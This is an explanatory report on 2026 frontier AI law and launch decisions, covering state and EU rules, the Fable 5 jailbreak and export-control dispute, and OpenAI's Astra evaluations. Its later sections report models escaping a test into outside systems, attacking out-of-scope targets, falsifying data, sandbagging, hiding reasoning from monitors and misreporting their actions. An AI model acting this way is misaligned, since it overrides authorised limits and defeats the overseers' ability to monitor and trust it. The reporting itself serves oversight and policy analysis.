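California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that would have banned releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment dropped the ban and replaced the earlier text with rules close to California's.

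The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. A Code of Practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security, explains how to meet the Act's requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way.

The California column below follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York column follows the amendment as printed by the New York State Senate (2026).

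| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; the Act presumes that the safety duties apply above 10²⁵ operations |
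| Due before or at release | A published safety framework; a transparency report on the model | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Act: notice to the European Commission, testing, risk reduction and security. Code: a framework and a report on the model for the EU's AI Office |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
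| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The European penalty is far larger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is less than that company's revenue for half an hour. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law gives to anyone.

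A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and New York does not require state approval of the model.

### What the lawyers check

The lawyers first need to know how much computing was used to train the model. Both state laws count later training as well as the original run. If a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, even though neither stage does on its own. Further training could therefore take an existing model over the threshold.

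Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. A limited release to selected customers counts, so the transparency report is due then, even if general release is months away. Giving outside testers access to the model does not count if the main purpose is to evaluate it.

In its transparency report, which can be a system card, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The EU's Code goes further and expects signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

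Some duties apply even if the company never launches the model. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A large developer that cancelled the launch of a powerful model but let its staff keep using it would therefore still have to send a summary of any such assessment.

The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Both define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a model breaks into another company's systems, as one of OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer must report it only if somebody is hurt, the harm is catastrophic, or the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that raised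 the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Under the EU's Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

Other steps remain voluntary in the United States, including the Seoul commitments, most outside testing and early access for government testers. But a company can make a voluntary step binding by writing it into its safety framework.

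### When a company's own policy becomes law

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks it, without having to show that anyone was harmed. New York's law works the same way. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

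These rules give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. In the earlier hypothetical dispute over a biology filter, the engineers wanted it to catch 95% of dangerous test requests, but it caught 91% on its loose setting. If the company had published the 95% target as a condition of release, launching with the loose setting would clearly break the law. If it had promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the attorney general would have to prove that 91% was insufficient. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend the second wording, even though the public would learn much more from the first.

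OpenAI shows some sign of this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written mainly to comply with California and EU law, is looser about outside testing than its older *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also withdrew some firm commitments less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing alone does not show that the law was the reason.

The laws only slightly limit how vague a framework can be. A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its capability thresholds and how it reviews safeguards before a launch. New York, unlike California, requires the company to describe these "in detail". A company can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could in principle weaken a promise and launch a model before explaining the change, although its transparency report would still have to describe the steps it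 took under the framework.

A $1 million penalty is too small to change most launch decisions by itself. A public lawsuit by the attorney general would probably hurt the developer more, and private lawsuits that cite the broken promise might too.

### Lawsuits over past launches

Members of the public cannot collect the penalties in the two state laws, but they can sue under ordinary liability law. They might argue that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that it sold a defective product.

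In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide make both arguments about ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to launch it one day before a Google event in May 2024. Seven more lawsuits filed that November allege that the company cut testing from months to one week. OpenAI denies that it caused the teenager's death.

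These cases concern harm to individual users, not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, but the allegation of rushed testing could apply to any launch. If a court let such a claim proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal emails, test results and records of who objected. A written dissent, which OpenAI's training guidelines now require for safety cases, would help the plaintiffs if the company had ignored it. That gives executives a reason to take dissent seriously, but it could also lead staff to put less in writing.

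### The executive order of June 2

No federal law sets safety requirements for a frontier launch the way SB 53 does, but on June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew that draft on May 21 after reportedly worrying that it would hold back American companies in competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

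The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

1. The government develops classified tests of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
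3. Developers and the government may work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the limited release, so a participating developer gives the government access to the model before its first selected customers. Whether this delays a launch depends on what other work remains. If the safeguards need another month of work, government staff can test the model's abilities during that time, but they cannot properly test safeguards that the company has not yet built.

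The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary process could find dangers early but would miss models from developers that declined to take part. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order ties the term "covered frontier model" to hacking ability but does not define it further.

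Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The government used a different power against Anthropic ten days later, seven weeks before the voluntary process was due.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

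On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

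Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, with the government's involvement, to block the technique in the report. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both sets extremely strong. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline. The new classifier inconvenienced users by wrongly flagging routine coding and debugging requests more often.

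#### The two sides' arguments

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, made the government's case most fully in public. Rozenshtein reports that, according to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

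Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. When it gave weaker models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight weaker models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that the technique had only unlocked requests that were probably harmless and that Fable 5 blocked as a safety margin.

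This comparison is good evidence that the specific outputs in the report were not dangerous, although Anthropic ran it itself. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because a method that gets one harmless request past a filter might also work on a harmful one. A government might reasonably want to know whether it does before letting millions of people use the model. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's special hacking abilities, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

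Even if the government was right about the danger, its order was a poor fit for the problem. The order restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 online for Americans without fixing the reported weakness. An American criminal could then have kept using the jailbreak. The order would also have prevented a foreign researcher at Anthropic from helping to fix it.

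#### Was it legal?

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it on June 16. The Commerce Department had cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its restrictions to foreign nationals of every country. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

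A more basic problem is that answering a foreign national's question may not count as an export. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the person receives the technology itself. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't receive its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

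The department could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, a danger Anthropic often warns about. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail because export rules already exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein found the legal theory more plausible, because a dangerous answer might itself count as controlled technology. But the letter targeted the models, not particular answers.

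On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. It argues that cloud access to a model is not an export, and that Fable's outputs may be protected as informational material. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Much of the June dispute was about the severity of one jailbreak, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. On June 30 Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four measures and began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its announcement gave no numerical scale, so the scores below use an invented scale from 0 to 4.

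In a hypothetical case, a researcher privately reports a prompt that makes a model with safeguards write working attacks on one brand of office router. Weaker models can find the router's flaws but cannot write the attacks. The prompt works about one time in ten, and a skilled person has to repair the code.

| Measure | What it asks | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take someone beyond existing tools? | 3 | Other available models cannot write the attacks |
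| Breadth | How many different harmful tasks does it work for? | 1 | It works for one brand of router |
| Ease of weaponization | How little human effort does an attack take? | 1 | It needs many tries and an expert |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone get hold of the technique? | 1 | Only the researcher and the company know it |

The total is 6 out of 16. If someone then posts the prompt online with a program that retries it and repairs the code, ease might rise to 3 and discoverability to 4. That would bring the total to 11, even though the model and its filter are unchanged. A company therefore has to rescore a jailbreak as news of it spreads.

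However, simply adding the scores can overrate a prompt that is almost harmless. Suppose a well-known prompt always works, on many kinds of task, but gets only help that any search engine would give. It could score 0 for capability gain, 3 for breadth and 4 for each of the other two, for a total of 11, the same as the leaked router attack. Multiplying the capability gain by the sum of the other three scores would be better, because the router attack would then score 24 and the almost harmless prompt 0.

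Scored this way, Amazon's finding would get zero by Anthropic's account and perhaps a high score by Sacks's. The four measures would have narrowed the argument to whether weaker tools can do the same thing, which both sides could test.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them on the same day it announced that the government had lifted the controls.

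### GPT-5.6's limited release

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, but at the government's request it released them only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the models generally available as soon as possible. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request therefore delayed the broad launch by at least 12 days.

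It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as "vetted by the federal government". OpenAI cooperated but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI had received no legally binding public order, but it had just seen its competitor Anthropic receive one.

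### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had made the argument earlier for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He conceded that no single step created a licence, but argued that the June order, the action against Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6 together amounted to one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on June 26, so the view is not limited to the president's usual opponents.

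The order's disclaimer is the obvious objection. Just Security adds that the president would have needed authority from Congress or an existing law to create mandatory licensing lawfully. Before the Fable 5 episode, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as evidence that the administration had little desire to regulate AI.

But the disclaimer covers only one section of the order, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable 5 without contradicting the order. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department's letter made both of Anthropic's models subject to an export licence requirement. So for 18 days Anthropic needed an export licence to serve most of the world.

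GPT-5.6 is a harder case because OpenAI agreed to the government's request. Whether a request works like a licence depends on what happens to a company that refuses. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request and the export controls followed. Although Sacks was defending the government, his account is some of the best evidence for its critics. However, Rozenshtein reported in mid-June that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which suggests a dispute with one company more than a general system. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

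These two cases make a good argument that the government controlled frontier launches in June and early July. Whether it still does depends on the voluntary framework, which the White House finalised in August but had not published a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether a participating company may also share its model with foreign governments.

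For a company planning a launch, the secrecy may be worse than an ordinary licence, because a licence applicant can usually read the criteria, learn who decides and appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their hacking tests classified but publish the level of ability that triggers a review. The testers' independence also matters. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had begun receiving informal reports from the Commerce Department's AI testing staff. This could speed up decisions but also make it easier for politics to influence them.

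Anthropic does not object to a government veto. Days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. He wanted to limit that power to four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Fable 5 order came with no published standard or advance notice, and its stated legal basis did not mention the jailbreak that had prompted it.

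## What happens when a model is not safe enough near its launch date?

The US government acted against Fable 5 after its launch. Developers can also find a problem themselves in the last weeks before a launch, and must then decide whether it is serious enough to change the plan. OpenAI misjudged one such problem in 2025, and the rule it adopted afterwards helps explain why it cancelled a much more capable model in 2026.

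### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised poor ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and restoring the earlier version took about a day.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery. It launched the update based on the evaluation and trial results, and in a review the following week it called this the wrong decision.

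The review also suggested that one cause was a training reward OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The same tendency could explain why the trial went well, in which case a longer trial would not have revealed the fault either.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, made-up facts and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials went well. The *Preparedness Framework* could not have been used to block a launch over such problems, because it covers only severe harms and has no threshold for flattery.

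### Two problems in one summer

The events that delayed GPT-6 Astra began with a different model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, and into Hugging Face's systems. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, OpenAI's staff had dismissed an alert triggered by agents using an improvised message board to move through the network.

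Astra took no part in the break-in, but its own test results led OpenAI to conclude on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

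OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on August 18. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The break-in therefore seems to have caused the training pause, while Astra's test results caused the extra restrictions on Astra.

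The two problems needed different work. OpenAI could respond to the break-in by isolating its research systems and watching them more closely, whichever model was running. To release Astra, it also had to find out how dangerous the model was and protect it against misuse by customers.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI first gave Astra a benchmark in which models try to exploit known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but it may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used that instead.

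OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's best success rate was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws.

In the most demanding tests, OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas, and Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

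Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1. One way for a model to meet the definition of Critical is to develop working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published evidence describes success against two such systems, and Irregular's results count against a Critical rating, so a sceptic could argue that Astra fell just short. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. It had already spent weeks building safeguards for a Critical model, so a lower rating would have saved it little work.

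OpenAI released two models related to Astra, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. Unlike with Astra, the Safety Advisory Group recommended treating both as below Critical, and OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI had to show that outsiders could not easily misuse Astra and that Astra would not cause damage on its own. These are some of the main results in the system card. Unless noted, they are for the model alone, without the classifiers and monitors used with it in deployment.

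| Test | What OpenAI or its partner measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking jailbreaks | Share of adversarial prompts refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks | Share of adversarial prompts refused | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Hidden instructions, tested by Gray Swan with Astra's safeguards on | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks planted in an agent's reading material succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |
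| Blocked commands | Share of runs in which the model tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Share of runs in which the model worked around an obstacle such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Decoy systems | Share of runs with a serious attack on a system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work | Share of tasks with an unintended result, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

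As OpenAI acknowledges, the jailbreak comparison favours Astra, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise particular attacks. Even so, about one hacking prompt in twelve got past the model, which is why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

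OpenAI based the decoy test on the Hugging Face break-in. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a vulnerable system nearby that held a copy of the answer. The model could cheat by attacking that system or keep working on a problem it would probably never solve. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 55.4% of the time. Astra never cheated, and it solved 1.3% of the problems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar test, but Astra's rate is zero in every version.

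A zero on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to win their developers' trust. When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

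Astra was much better at obeying a clear rule than at inferring one. It often considered whether an action was within scope and then went ahead anyway. It also often asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it proceeded after receiving only automated replies.

Astra sometimes suspected that the environment was fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, but the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

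The same doubt applies to Astra's good results. Apollo Research ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned.

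### Reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI's least reassuring finding was about monitorability, or how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. Astra wrote shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left out the evidence a monitor would need. It was also far better at controlling what its reasoning contained.

OpenAI measured this control by giving models a problem and an odd rule for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In the UK institute's own version of the test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Following such a rule is harmless, but a model that can do it might also be able to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning.

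OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to deliberately fail its exam on dangerous knowledge while avoiding detection. Both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor built to spot deliberate failure in their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

In another test, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

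Astra can't conceal everything. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while writing software. The problems needed at least 1,000 tokens of work, and a monitor with access to everything always detected this work. A harmful plan that takes long reasoning would therefore probably show up, but a simple one might not.

This finding also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments that Astra behaves better. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. The monitor relied partly on the model's reasoning, so a model whose reasoning revealed less could draw fewer flags without behaving any better. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases, there were about 81 in total. If Astra had just as many, the monitor caught only 42% of them. A drop that large is possible but would be surprising, and Astra also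 did better in the tests of blocked commands and decoys, where the actions themselves show the misbehaviour. Astra probably does behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference may be smaller than the flags suggest.

OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that grading the reasoning in training was not the cause, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not either. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary, doubts the claim about architecture. It points to a new technique called recurrent depth, which generally means running information through the same layers of a network several times. This could let a model do more work without writing anything down. The commentary uses the phrase "exactly the scary combination" for a model that misbehaves less often but hides its actions better.

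OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considered the model's better behaviour more important than the monitor's reduced ability to observe it. It said that if later models became harder to monitor in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

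### What OpenAI released on September 3

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. By then the company had made Astra refuse more requests, added monitors for customers' agents and restricted the model's hacking abilities.

With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% under the lighter safeguards designed for vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue. Even with the lighter safeguards, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests. OpenAI could therefore release a model with Critical abilities without giving most customers much access to them.

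OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. They might interrupt long tasks that had no obvious connection to hacking.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that the launch was off. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

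Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately. Ray adds that the model did not check back for further directions.

Destructive mistakes and false reports make each other worse. If an agent deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user may be able to restore them. If it claims that it only tidied a folder, the user may not find out until the backups are gone. GPT-6.1's main selling point, its ability to do more work alone, made these faults more dangerous because it gave people fewer chances to notice them.

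The measures that had made Astra's release acceptable would not have solved this problem. Refusing dangerous requests does not help when the request is harmless. Limiting access to vetted customers would not have helped much either, because an honest bank can lose data to an overreaching agent as easily as anyone else. Monitoring would have caught some of the damage, but OpenAI's monitors can intervene too late, and Astra had just shown that they could observe less than before.

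The cancellation also follows from the argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra, which was that weaker monitoring was acceptable because the model behaved better than its predecessor. That argument could not justify releasing a successor that behaved worse unless the successor was also much easier to monitor.

It is harder to say how unsafe GPT-6.1 was. OpenAI said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a near miss. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, but the decline could have been large or small. Comparing each model with the one before it helps stop standards from slipping, but is a poor measure of absolute safety. GPT-6.1 could have been safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and still have failed the comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

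OpenAI continued to sell agents that work with little supervision. The day after it confirmed the cancellation, it launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle recurring work through email, Slack and other services. In one test, OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 written to trick them into actions such as leaking private information or diverting payments, and none of the attacks worked. After deciding not to launch a more capable model that had failed its tests, the company was evidently still willing to launch a riskier kind of product on a model that had passed them.

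### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. For customers, the cancellation worked much like a delay, because they had expected an upgrade in October and got one roughly two to six weeks late.

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 implies that it judged the new model acceptable on the points where GPT-6.1 had failed. The release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the faults out of GPT-6.1, trained an earlier checkpoint differently, added controls that made the same faults less dangerous, or lowered its standards for release.

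The best evidence on whether the cancellation led to a real improvement would be scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same two evaluations, with the same graders. If GPT-6.2 had matched GPT-6 on both, the improvement would have been real. OpenAI would also need tests that it had not used while fixing the problem, because a model trained repeatedly against one test of honesty may learn to pass that test without becoming more honest elsewhere. OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-6 Astra after training had finished, which helps reduce this risk.

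OpenAI's work over the summer may also have helped. On August 28, it restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra under stricter security and alignment requirements. But GPT-6.1 failed only a month later, so the stricter requirements did not remove the need for a final check.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of all new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, a broader step than cancelling a particular model. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale because the pause covers only new models.

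In June Anthropic had faced much the same problem but launched Fable 5 anyway, with nearly all of biology blocked. The November pause implies that Anthropic no longer considers that solution good enough for its next models. Either the filters might let too much through on a stronger model, or blocking even more harmless work would make the product too frustrating to use. In both cases, better classifiers would allow Anthropic to launch again.

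Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and moved staff to safety work. A pause in public releases would not have addressed the risks of internal use, where employees can give a model access to valuable code and systems. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This gives its staff time to find problems before the model can affect the development of later models.

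OpenAI had taken a similar approach with Astra. Even after the model passed the alignment evaluation for internal use, OpenAI restricted it for a period before offering it more widely to staff as a coding agent. Both companies now treat internal deployment as a kind of launch, with its own tests and delays.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build and release a model, including whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

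### Which findings led to which response

Across these cases, the response depended mainly on whether the company could fix the problem without changing the model itself.

| Finding | Case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People could misuse the model, but a filter can recognise many of the dangerous requests | Astra's High rating in biology | Filters and refusals |
| People could misuse the model, and defenders need the same abilities as attackers | Astra's hacking abilities | Limits, with more access for vetted users |
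| The company does not yet know how capable the model is, or its own systems are not secure enough | Astra in August | Delay |
| The filters are not good enough for the next models | Anthropic in November | A pause in all general releases |
| The model itself behaves worse | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation |
| The model's behaviour is harder to monitor | GPT-6 Astra | Release, with more monitoring and a public warning |

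In the final weeks before a launch, a company can add a filter or check customers' identities. If it delays the launch, it can use the time to test the model or secure its computers. It is much less likely to correct a model's tendency to deceive in that time, because it has to retrain the model and then test whether the change holds up in new situations. GPT-4o's flattery was also hard to correct quickly. OpenAI first tried giving the model new instructions, but soon went back to the earlier version.

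With so few cases, commercial considerations could explain some of the differences. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it cancelled GPT-6.1, so its customers still had a very strong model. The company had no comparable substitute when it was deciding about GPT-6 Astra. Companies may find it easier to cancel an upgrade than the first model of a new generation.

The UK institute's results are one reason to take that possibility seriously. GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised scope, which is one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with monitors and a published warning. A reasonable explanation is that GPT-6 Astra was an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6.1 was a step back from GPT-6 Astra. But by that reasoning, whether a fault blocks a launch depends partly on how badly the previous model behaved.

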